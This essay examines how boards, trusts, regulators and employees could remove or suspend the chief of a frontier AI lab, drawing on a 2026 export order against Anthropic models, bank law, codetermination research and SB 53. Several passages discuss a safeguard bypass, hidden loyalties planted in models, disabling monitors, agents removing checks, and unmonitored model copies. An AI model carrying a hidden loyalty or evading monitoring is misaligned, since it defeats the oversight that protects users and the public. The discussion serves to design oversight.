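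The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. It was addressed to Amodei by name, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time.

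Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that the known bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. But according to a US official quoted by Axios, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it do more.

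On June 26 Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behaviour in Amazon's report and agreed to work with the government on rules for its future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

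The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on a power over emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model as a controlled export, and for years it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

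Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader AI safety rules, the department may be able to issue only private orders to single companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

Amodei kept his position through the dispute. Tom Brown, a co-founder with more technical expertise, took a larger part in the talks, but a source told Axios that nobody had replaced Amodei. When an interviewer asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic", and explained that the company had done what the government asked (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

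Acting on the product made sense in this case. If a model has weak safeguards and the chief is honest, the company can repair the model, and officials do not need to judge anyone's character. The order was also easy to reverse. However, customers lost access for almost three weeks to a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Suspending the chief would have kept the product available.

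The same evidence would probably not have justified removing Amodei under the banking test. An official could have called the release an unsafe practice and pointed to possible harm, but the dispute was about the severity of a technical weakness, not about personal dishonesty or willful disregard for safety. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the American and British governments before release and had said openly that no lab could make them perfect. A fit-and-proper test would have given officials more discretion by letting them question Amodei's judgment.

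An order like this one would do little against a dangerous chief. The order cut off customers and foreign staff but, as Anthropic described it, did not prevent the company's American employees from using the models internally. The government could write a broader order that also froze internal use, but officials would need someone inside the lab to check that the chief complied.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

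American bank supervision depends on a large permanent staff. According to the FDIC's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency alone had more than 6,300 employees at the start of 2025 and just over 5,000 a year later, after heavy cuts. A new examiner takes three years to train. Examiners review the accounts, interview managers and return regularly, so a regulator may know a bank well by the time it considers removing someone. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in the spring of 2023.

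No government has examiners with a comparable presence inside the AI labs. In June, American officials learned of the problem with Fable 5 from Amazon. A regulator in that position would depend on rivals, investors and employees to report a chief, and some of them would have their own reasons for wanting the chief gone.

Banking's standards are also more settled, though not completely. American banking law has used the phrase "unsafe or unsound practices" since the 1930s, yet the OCC and the FDIC were still proposing a definition in October 2025. Even so, bank managers can judge roughly where the limits are from decades of orders and court decisions. In June, AI experts could not agree whether one bypass was dangerous or routine. A regulator who removed a chief over a question like that would be taking a side in a technical argument and might be proved wrong within months.

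Replacing a bank's chief is usually manageable because thousands of people have run banks or large parts of them. Far fewer people have run a frontier lab, and the staff may refuse to work for a successor, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. These problems matter more for a permanent ban, which could remove one of the industry's few experienced leaders, than for a suspension of a few weeks, especially if other executives already handle the lab's daily management.

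A regulator can have the power to remove executives even in an industry with few companies. The Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group not much larger than the leading AI labs. The statute (on govinfo) and regulations (on eCFR) let it remove their executives for misconduct under almost the same three-part test that applies to bankers. But when the agency replaced the chiefs of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, as the housing market collapsed, it did so by taking control of both companies, which did not require proving that either man was dishonest.

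The state's own interests are harder to deal with. Governments worry about banks mainly because banks can fail, but they also want AI labs to supply their armies and stay ahead of foreign competitors. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An official who could also declare Amodei unfit would have had a much stronger threat. It is just as plausible that officials may tolerate a dangerous chief because the lab is giving the government what it wants.

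One reply is that governments could put evaluators inside the labs and make better use of outside auditors. In June, two government agencies examined Anthropic's changes, rejected some and approved a better version within three weeks, which suggests that technical supervision is possible. Evaluators already inside the lab could have started with more knowledge and perhaps avoided shutting off the models for everyone.

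The accord's auditors do not yet fill that role. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to the board, not to a regulator. The auditor's task is to assess whether controls on models work, not to investigate the chief, who can order staff to switch those controls off. To help with a removal, auditors would need access to records of how models are used internally, including by the chief, and a duty to tell the government if they found serious misconduct or if management obstructed them. The chief should not be able to dismiss them. Internal safety teams would need similar protection, along the lines Caputo recommends for OpenAI's testers.

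Evaluators and auditors would improve the evidence much sooner than they would help settle the standards. Agreeing on how much risk a model should be allowed to pose may take years, but an auditor can establish within days whether a chief lied to it, hid a copy of a model or ordered someone to delete a log. Such acts are close to the personal dishonesty that American bank law requires for removal, and officials can judge them without resolving disputes about how AI systems behave. A power to suspend a chief for them is therefore easier to defend than a licence to lead, which would require officials to predict how someone will behave with technology that nobody has had before.

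## Should employees have a say?

Boards, trustees and regulators rely on a lab's employees for evidence about its chief executive, and a dismissal can fail if the employees reject it. Employees can influence a removal by leaving, refusing particular work, reporting what they have seen or, if the company's rules allow it, voting.

The threat to leave is the strongest of these powers and the hardest to control. It brought Sam Altman back in 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to go to Microsoft. It could also force out a chief executive whom the board was too timid to dismiss. But it works by endangering the whole company, and if employees do leave, the chief executive still controls the models and computers, with fewer people around to object.

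Refusing work does less damage. An engineer can decline to make an unmonitored copy of a model, and a systems administrator can decline to restore a suspended chief executive's access. Either refusal can stop a dangerous act within minutes, before the board has met. A refusal lasts only until the chief executive finds someone more willing, so it can give the board time to remove the executive but cannot substitute for removal.

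Reports from employees give directors evidence about a chief executive's conduct. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that two executives suddenly began telling the directors in October 2023 about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. Toner thinks both have since tried to play down what they said.

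Employees who report concerns can lose their jobs, though the reasons are usually disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said the company formally warned him after he took security concerns to the board, and later gave those concerns as a reason for firing him. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denies, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Gizmodo reported that Altman apologised the same year for contracts that put former employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

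Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of mishandled information and did not link the firings to METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

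OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The effect on other employees may be similar either way, because people who do not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure they are following it.

Few lab employees have a vote that could affect a removal. At Anthropic, for example, employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters. A secret vote would let employees oppose a chief executive anonymously, but most never see what the chief executive does in private. Suppose 60 people in a company of 3,000 discover that the chief executive is misusing a model. If all 60 switch to voting against the chief executive, support falls by only two percentage points.

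### What a petition measures

About 91 percent of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter, but that is poor evidence of how many thought the directors were wrong about Altman, because many had other reasons to sign.

Money was one reason for OpenAI employees to sign the open letter calling for Sam Altman's return. *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (DailyAI, 2023) reports that the company's recent $86 billion valuation would let employees cash in some of their stock options. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, thought some people signed because of the coming share sale, and others because they loved their team or feared losing their jobs. She also said the staff had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned at once with a board of his choosing. An employee who believed every accusation against him could sensibly have signed to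 save the company.

Signatures were also visible, and some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of interviews by Business Insider. Toner said that people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were frightened of what he would do if he stayed in power. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, notes that a large share of the few who did not sign were gone six months later. They may have left because they disliked the company's direction, but he argues that if they suffered for not signing, many of their colleagues probably signed to protect themselves.

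A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign, but he did not sign, because the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

Outside offers made it less risky for OpenAI's employees to sign the threat to leave. Microsoft had promised them jobs, and Salesforce's chief, Marc Benioff, was also courting them (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Some signers may not have intended to leave. One former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff, and others disliked the idea of working for a large, bureaucratic company.

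These accounts come from a director who lost her seat and from a small number of interviews, so they cannot establish how many signatures were insincere. The letter was better evidence of what employees would do in public than of what they believed, and a board planning a dismissal needs to know both.

A petition that a lab's leaders support is no easier to interpret. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so signing looked safe for their employees. Even so, only 394 of OpenAI's thousands of employees signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. If so few signed under those conditions, a rule that required half the staff to sign against their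 own chief executive would probably never be triggered.

### Employee directors in Europe

The best research on giving employees a formal say is on codetermination, the practice of reserving board seats for employee representatives. It mostly measures pay and productivity, but it also tests the fear that employee directors would damage the company.

German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with roughly 500 to 2,000 workers, and half of it in larger ones. In those larger companies the chair, generally a shareholder representative, can break ties. Employees vote by secret ballot, and the members they elect have the same standing as the others.

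A change in German law created a natural experiment on employee directors. Stock corporations founded before August 10, 1994 had to keep giving employees a third of board seats, however small the company was. Those founded later had no employee directors unless they grew past 500 workers. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared companies founded within two years of the cutoff. They estimated that employee directors raised pay by 0.4 to 2.3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and could rule out an effect above 4 percent. Output per worker was, if anything, 2 to 8 percent higher, and the companies with employee directors had more capital. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted the opposite, that workers with board seats would consume a company's assets and make it hard to raise money.

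Studies elsewhere have found similar results. In Finland, a 1991 reform gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. According to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), the reform raised wages slightly and productivity by more. The paper also describes a comparison of 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019, which found that ten major reforms had no significant effect on wages or economic growth, although those estimates are much less precise. One explanation the paper gives is that shareholders can nearly always outvote the employees' directors.

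These results are fairly good evidence that a minority of employee directors does not ruin a company, but they are weak evidence about removals because none of them measures whether boards with employee directors are better at dismissing bad chief executives. Most of the companies in the 1994 comparison also had fewer than 500 workers. A frontier lab's employees may own enough stock to think like investors, which would make their director less independent in decisions about removal.

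### Four designs and two chiefs

A formal role for staff has to work in two difficult cases: when the chief executive is popular but dangerous, and when they are sound but unpopular, perhaps after delaying a profitable model or closing a favourite project. The table shows the likely result in each case.

| Design | Popular but dangerous chief | Unpopular but sound chief |
|---|---|---|
| Secret confidence vote that only advises the board | Wins, and can quote the result against the directors | Loses, but stays if the board is satisfied |
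| Petition that obliges the board to open a review | Faces a review if a small group knows enough to sign | Faces a review, and should survive a fair one |
| One elected staff director | Probably gains an ally on the board | Gains an opponent whom the other directors can outvote |
| Staff veto over reinstatement | Returns with the staff's approval | Cannot return, even if an inquiry finds no wrongdoing |

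A confidence vote is most useful before a board acts. OpenAI's directors misjudged how staff would react to Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, and a recent secret vote could have corrected their view. A board could hold the vote every six months, so that calling one would not imply an accusation, and have an outside firm count the ballots. Directors should treat strong support as a sign of how hard a dismissal would be, not as evidence that the chief executive did nothing wrong. Secrecy removes the fear of retaliation, but employees about to sell shares would still have a reason to vote in a way that protects the price.

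Results for each team would be more informative, especially if the safety staff had lost confidence in a chief executive whom everyone else supported. But in a team of ten, colleagues could often guess how each other had voted.

The review petition does not depend on majority opinion, so it has the best chance against a popular chief executive. But even a low threshold can be too high when the evidence is secret. A 5 percent threshold at OpenAI in 2023 would have required 39 signatures, and only two executives had brought the directors their accounts. Altman would very likely have found out while they sought the other 37. Employees should be able to sign confidentially with an outside lawyer, and one person with direct evidence of serious misconduct should be able to start a review alone.

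Unlike an ordinary complaint, a petition would oblige the board to respond. Toner said that managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, had apparently twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Under the proposed rule, a board that received such a request would have to examine the evidence and record its reasons for acting or not. The rule should bar a second petition on the same facts, to protect a sound chief executive from repeated reviews.

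A director elected by employees would not have changed the outcome of any vote at OpenAI in 2023. Even if a seventh director had sided with Altman, the board would have dismissed him by four votes to three. After Sutskever changed his mind, the three independent directors could still have outvoted him and the employee director. An employee director might have helped more by explaining the decision. Having seen the evidence, that director could have told the staff that the board had a serious case, and they might have trusted an elected colleague more than a one-sentence announcement.

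An employee-elected director loyal to the chief executive might reveal a planned dismissal. OpenAI's directors took care to keep their plan from Altman in 2023. The rules could exclude a director who had a close personal tie to the chief executive, but excluding one merely for being sympathetic would defeat the purpose of the election. A Delaware company would also have to give employees a class of stock with the right to elect the director.

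The veto is the worst of the four designs. It would almost certainly not have kept Altman out, and it could turn the brief suspension of an innocent but disliked chief executive into a permanent removal, so directors would hesitate to suspend anyone. A veto could help if a controlling stockholder tried to restore a chief executive whom the staff had good reason to fear, but that stockholder could repeal the veto unless the law or the company's charter protected it.

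### When AI does the work

Employees' threats to leave or refuse work are effective only because the lab needs them, and AI is taking over part of their work. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help about 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

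Neither figure means that the lab could do without the same share of its staff. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the agents still failed to finish more than half of them unaided. Fortune (2026) reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems.

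A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI might now survive a walkout that would have destroyed it in 2023, but fall far behind its rivals. OpenAI has reported 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each human workday, although eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this does not mean 3.1 times the scientific output. The calculation generously assumes that an agent does as much in a day as a person. If 700 of 770 employees left, the remaining 70 and their agents could do the work of 287 people. A rival that still had 770 employees, with as much agent labour for each, could do the work of about 3,160. The 70 could run more agents on the computers their colleagues no longer used, but they would have to direct and check them all.

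AI weakens the power to refuse much sooner, because a chief executive with a dangerous plan needs to replace only the few people who would have to carry it out. Each person replaced is also one fewer who could report it. In OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The people who monitor training runs may therefore be among the first the lab stops needing, and they are well placed to notice a run that nobody can explain.

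The same change could help a board that dismisses a popular but dangerous chief. If agents can keep essential work going for a few weeks, the directors have less reason to give in to a mass resignation. But this depends on who controls the agents, because a dismissed chief who can still give them orders could use them to continue the forbidden project. A suspension would therefore have to cut off that access immediately.

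Labs can also deliberately preserve employees' power to refuse. They could require two employees from different teams to approve any copying of an unreleased model or any change to its monitoring, even if AI agents do all the technical work. The chief executive would still need two people to agree, and either could refuse and tell the board.

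## What grounds should count, and how would anyone know?

A board can usually dismiss its chief executive without giving a reason. A trust, a safety committee or a regulator needs tighter limits, because if it could suspend a chief executive for any reason, it could end up directing the business. Its removal trigger therefore has to state what the chief executive must have done. Stated grounds also help a board, because directors who can name the rule that was broken can explain the dismissal to staff. OpenAI's directors could tell their staff very little when they dismissed their chief executive in 2023.

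### Seven possible grounds

| Ground | Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical incapacity | Illness, injury or captivity leaves the chief unable to make or communicate reasoned decisions | Reports from two independent doctors or, if they cannot reach the chief, sworn accounts from colleagues |
| Deceiving the overseers | The chief knowingly gives directors, trustees, auditors or regulators false information, or hides something the lab's rules require the chief to report | The statement, and a record showing that the chief knew otherwise |
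| Secretly changing whom a model serves | The chief makes a model favour a person or group and hides this from the people who must approve it | Training records, the model's standing instructions, and testimony from whoever did the work |
| Disabling or evading safeguards | The chief weakens or bypasses a control on a model, or gets someone else to do so, without the required approval | Logs of changes and copies |
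| Private use of unreleased models for power | The chief uses a model outside the lab's approved purposes to gain control over the lab, a government or an opponent | Usage records that the chief cannot edit |
| Serious crime | The chief commits a felony involving violence, dishonesty or the lab's technology | A conviction, a guilty plea or direct proof of the acts |
| Breach of the safety policy | The chief knowingly orders or allows a material breach of the lab's written policy | The policy as it stood that day, the order, and the gap where a test or approval should be |

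Executive contracts already define disability, but their waiting periods are too long for a lab. One contract on CapEdge, a database of company filings, requires an illness that keeps the executive from working for more than three consecutive months, or more than 26 weeks in a year. That may be a sensible threshold for ending someone's employment, but a lab cannot leave its models without a competent chief for three months. A manic episode is hard to recognize because the executive can speak fluently while making reckless decisions with great confidence. Colleagues may mistake the illness for boldness, and doctors may disagree. A new chief could agree in advance to be examined by doctors the board has already chosen. Refusing the examination would not prove incapacity, but it could justify suspending the chief for a few days. The rules should also separate illness from misconduct, as in another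 contract on CapEdge whose definition of cause excludes failures that result from illness.

A chief executive's failure to disclose something is harder to judge than a false statement. Sam Altman deceived OpenAI's directors if he knew that the joint safety committee had approved only one change to GPT-4 when he reported three, but not if he had misunderstood. A director could have checked what the committee had told him. The directors also complained that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and judging that omission requires deciding whether he should have told them. A lab can avoid such arguments by listing what its chief executive must report without being asked, such as skipped safety reviews, security breaches and personal interests in related businesses.

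Labs routinely shape their models' behaviour, so a ban on changing whom a model serves has to leave room for ordinary business. A chief may openly tell a model to recommend the lab's products. A classified version for an army is a harder case, because it follows a particular chain of command and the public may never hear of it. If the board and the lab's safety reviewers approved it, the chief has hidden nothing from them, and any objection is to their judgment. The holder of the trigger should not have to prove that a hidden loyalty works, because tests may miss one, and unapproved training to instil it is misconduct even if it fails.

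Staff also switch off safeguards for good reasons. Testers, for example, cannot measure what a model can do while a filter blocks its answers. Or suppose a faulty monitor starts shutting down a model that hospitals depend on, and the chief executive disables the monitor at night without waiting for approval. The rules could allow this if the chief executive tells the safety committee within 24 hours. If the chief executive hides the change, the emergency no longer excuses it, and the chief executive has also deceived the overseers.

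Private use of a model to gain power is the hardest of the seven grounds to apply, because seeking influence is part of a chief's job. A chief might ask an unreleased model how to win over a senator or outbid a rival. Customers can do the same with older models, though less well. A lab could permit such use on monitored systems but forbid the chief to use an unreleased model in any dispute over his or her own position. A chief's intent will usually be hard to prove, but it may be easier to show that the chief demanded an unmonitored copy, which is already a breach of safeguards.

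For crimes, the main choice is between requiring a conviction, which can take years, and relying on the board's own finding. One contract on CapEdge takes the second approach, covering acts "satisfying the elements" of a crime, as the company determines in good faith. A chief executive who kills someone while driving drunk has committed a serious crime, but one unrelated to AI. The board can dismiss that executive under its ordinary power, and a trust or regulator that exists to prevent the misuse of AI need not act.

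Breach of the safety policy seems the easiest ground to prove, but a chief executive who wants to skip a test can try to change the policy first. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public might learn of a weaker rule only after the developer has released a model under it. The board should have to approve any weakening of the policy in advance. Another drawback of this ground is that chief executives who can lose their jobs over a policy will want a vague one.

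### Why a disagreement is not enough

No one outside the board should be able to remove or suspend a chief executive over a disagreement about strategy or a release date. Reasonable people differ about how fast to move, and a trust or regulator that could suspend a chief executive over a release date would in effect set that date. The board can still dismiss the chief executive over strategy without showing cause.

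The best argument against limiting removal to misconduct is that honest but reckless chiefs may be more common than scheming ones. An honest but reckless chief hides nothing, breaks no rule and believes that a dangerous release is safe. If the board agrees, a trust or regulator that can act only on misconduct cannot intervene. A power to stop the release, as with the 2026 order against Anthropic's models, suits this case better than a power to remove the chief.

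A disagreement becomes misconduct when the chief defies a decision. Contracts already treat such defiance as cause for dismissal. One on CapEdge covers willful refusal to follow the board's lawful directives, but gives the executive 30 days after written notice to comply. That is far too long for a model release, because nobody can recall every copy once a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A chief who knowingly releases a model after the safety committee has halted it should get no second chance to comply.

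### Lists, standards and automatic events

CEO employment contracts are useful models, but they deal with money more than power. Kalfen (2026), in *2026 Study of CEO Employment Agreements*, examined 95 contracts between S&P 500 companies and their chiefs. The contracts leave the employment "at will" and mainly settle what happens to each side when it ends. All 95 deny severance pay after a dismissal for cause, and 73 percent give the chief a right to correct, or "cure", the conduct first. Chambers' *Employee Incentives 2026* (2026) advises both sides to negotiate with the definition of "cause" in mind, since the employer's protection depends on it. If a lab copied such a clause into a removal trigger, a term that limits severance disputes would then limit the lab's ability to remove its chief. The lab should also keep the grounds for removal out of the chief's contract, because 96 percent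 of these contracts require the chief's written consent to any change.

A closed list of grounds gives the chief fair warning and gives a court something to check, but it also shows a dishonest chief how to avoid triggering removal. The CapEdge contract that excludes illness counts dishonesty, illegal conduct and gross misconduct only if they pose a substantial risk of material injury to the company or its affiliates. A chief who planted a hidden loyalty in an AI model might make the company richer while putting people outside it at risk. Another contract on CapEdge treats an act as willful only if the executive lacked both good faith and a reasonable belief that it served the company. A chief who disabled monitoring to beat a rival could argue, perhaps correctly, that doing so served the company.

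The same contract creates another loophole by giving the chief a right to cure certain breaches within ten days. A chief who had copied an unreleased model could delete the copy after receiving notice and claim to have cured the breach, but the directors could not rule out a second copy. A chief can also act through others, for example by telling an AI agent to cut the cost of monitoring and letting it remove the checks. The list should therefore cover what a chief knowingly allows as well as what the chief orders.

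An open standard, such as "loss of confidence", covers conduct that nobody foresaw. Some contracts have terms nearly as broad: the CapEdge contract on defying directives also lists "materially unsatisfactory performance", and Law Insider's *Common use of Cause Clause in Contracts* gives a definition from 59 contracts that lists "incompetence" alongside dishonesty. A determined opponent could describe almost any chief executive in these terms. An investor angry about a delayed release, or an official whose demands the chief executive refused, could claim to have lost confidence, and no evidence could prove them wrong. A board has some reason to use such a power carefully because it has to live with the consequences of a bad dismissal, but an outside body may bear few of those consequences.

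Automatic triggers work without anyone needing the courage to act. If the chief executive's powers lapse when an audit is 30 days late, no director has to propose removing them and nobody can lobby against it. The 59 contracts contain a similar outside event, a "final cease-and-desist order", but it only gives the employer cause to dismiss the executive.

An automatic suspension rule gives power to whoever controls the event that triggers it. If an indictment were the trigger, a prosecutor could suspend a chief before any court had weighed the evidence. That risk is serious when the lab is in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon in 2026. A missed audit may be the auditor's fault, and a chief who controls the schedule can move the deadline. Indictments and missed audits are safer as grounds for opening an inquiry immediately, with automatic suspension reserved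 for something like a conviction, which the chief has had a full chance to contest.

A closed list of grounds for removal is best for an outside body, provided the list covers harm to the public as well as to the company. A board can keep its open discretion. An outside body could also have a narrow power to suspend the chief executive for a few days over conduct the list doesn't cover, while the directors examine a written account of what happened.

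### How the overseers could find out

A holder can use these grounds only if it learns the facts from someone other than the chief. The most direct way is for the people who run the safeguards to report to directors themselves. Mascellino notes that under the White House accord, a board committee should hear from these teams. Every committee meeting should include a session with the head of safety without the chief, because having to request one would alert the chief.

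Logs are better evidence of what a chief executive did than colleagues' recollections, but OpenAI's directors had mostly screenshots. A useful log records who copied a model, who changed its monitoring and who used it before release. Someone outside the chief executive's control should hold a duplicate, so that if an entry is deleted, the two copies no longer match. Every AI agent's actions should also be traceable to the person who gave the instruction, or a chief executive could act through an agent's account without being identified. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but lets them choose the method.

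Outside auditors can check whether the logs are complete, for example by comparing the computing power the lab used with its list of approved jobs. A large unexplained difference may point to a secret training run. Stan reports that the accord's deadline for auditors and internal safety teams is December 31, 2026, a month before its deadline for minimum standards. The first auditors may therefore start work before they have agreed standards to audit against.

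The audits have no completion date, so a lab could not automatically suspend its chief executive over a missed audit until its own rules set a deadline.

Evaluators who test a model's behavior might find a hidden loyalty or a missing safeguard, but their tests will rarely show who ordered it. They also need proof that they have the same model the lab uses internally, such as a matching digital fingerprint of the weights. Otherwise a chief executive could give them a clean version and keep the altered one.

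### What SB 53 does for a whistleblower

An employee may be the only person who can explain why a chief executive gave an order, but SB 53 does not protect every employee who reports a dangerous chief. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53 itself, to the authorities. Only "covered" employees, those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks most safety staff probably qualify, but the boundary is unclear.

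Suppose an engineer learns that the chief has given the next model a hidden loyalty. SB 53 treats a danger as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that crimes a person directs a model to commit fall outside the definition, however large they are, and a chief who uses a model to seize power is directing it. The engineer could argue that a model secretly loyal to the chief has evaded its users' control, but would be risking a career on that argument.

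Reporting a breach of the lab's own framework would be safer, because SB 53 makes that unlawful. If the framework bans unmonitored copies and unapproved changes to a model's loyalties, the engineer can report a specific violation without having to predict 50 casualties. A board could therefore widen its employees' protection by writing those bans into the framework as controls on catastrophic risk.

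To be protected, the employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not mention a lab's outside auditor, so an engineer who told the accord's auditor about the chief executive might have no protection. SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although LawAI notes that labs often use contractors for safety testing.

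Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who files a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, but it need not include anyone the employee has accused. That exception helps, but a subordinate of the chief executive may still run the channel, and three months is a long time if the chief executive is misusing a model now. A lab could have an outside law firm receive the reports and pass any accusation against the chief executive to the independent directors within a day.

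The law protects employees from retaliation more strongly through the courts than through fines. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also temporarily block the punishment and award legal fees. The labor commissioner can fine the lab at most $10,000. LawAI also found a mismatch in the law. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but if the lab identifies the employee and retaliates, the law protects the employee only if there was reasonable cause for the belief reported.

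### When the chief can ask an AI instead of the board

Directors also learn a lot from the chief executive, who comes to them for advice. Ferreira and Li argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, updated August 2026) that AI may reduce this flow of information and make boards less willing to dismiss anyone.

In one mathematical model, a chief finds a business problem, tries to solve it and learns whether the solution is right. Without AI, chiefs succeed half the time on average. A chief who fails can ask the board, which solves the problem with probability $1-\eta$, or privately ask an AI, which solves it with the lower probability $\kappa$. Asking the board reveals the failure, however. A chief who has failed once has a one-in-three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for a newcomer, so a tough board that learns of the failure will replace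 the chief.

The shareholders choose how independent the board is, which the model represents as the probability $\pi$ that it will be tough. They also set a bonus $w$ for a correct solution. If keeping the job is worth $B$ to the chief, a chief who has failed will tell the board only when

$$(1-\eta)w+(1-\pi)B \ge \kappa w+B.$$

The left side is the expected value of asking the board: a good chance of the bonus, but a risk of losing the job. The right side is the value of asking the AI, which offers a smaller chance of the bonus and a safe job. Rearranging gives the most independent board that a chief will still confide in:

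$$\pi \le \frac{(1-\eta-\kappa)w}{B}.$$

As the AI improves, $\kappa$ rises and this limit falls. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board. That makes the chief executive's job more secure, so shareholders can motivate the chief executive with a smaller bonus, which lowers the limit further.

In one of the paper's diagrams, the board solves 60 percent of problems and the AI solves 20 percent. The best probability of a tough board then falls from 50 percent without AI to about 28 percent with it. Half of chiefs fail and only those who fail risk dismissal, so the dismissal rate falls from 25 percent to about 14 percent. Ferreira and Li chose these values to illustrate the model, not to describe real companies.

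The chief in the model never consults the AI instead of the board, but having the option is enough to make the shareholders accept a weaker board. This leaves the company worse off and the chief no better off. AI that makes the chief more skilled also leads to a friendlier board, but in that case the company gains overall because the chief solves more problems. Giving the directors AI helps only if it improves their advice considerably more than it improves the chief's alternative. If the board's advantage over the AI stays the same, the board still becomes less independent.

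These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the board acts as one person and always advises better than the AI. If the AI became the better adviser, a failing chief would stop asking the board at all. That may already describe some frontier labs, given how capable their own models have become. The results also assume that shareholders choose the board freely, whereas a trust or a founder chooses many of the directors at the labs. Finally, they assume that the chief's use of AI is private. A lab can log what its chief asks its own models, but not what the chief asks a rival's model on a personal phone.

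Little direct evidence supports the model so far. Ferreira and Li cite a survey in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than half in 2025, and experiments in which people largely stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI answer was available. Both fit the model, but neither measured what chief executives tell their boards or how often boards dismiss them.

In the model, it makes no difference whether the board can sometimes discover the problem by itself, because the board then helps to solve it and the chief fares just as well as if he or she had asked for help. This result does not apply to a dangerous chief, so it is not a reason to reject logs and auditors. Directors who discover that a chief has a hidden loyalty will not help the chief act on it.

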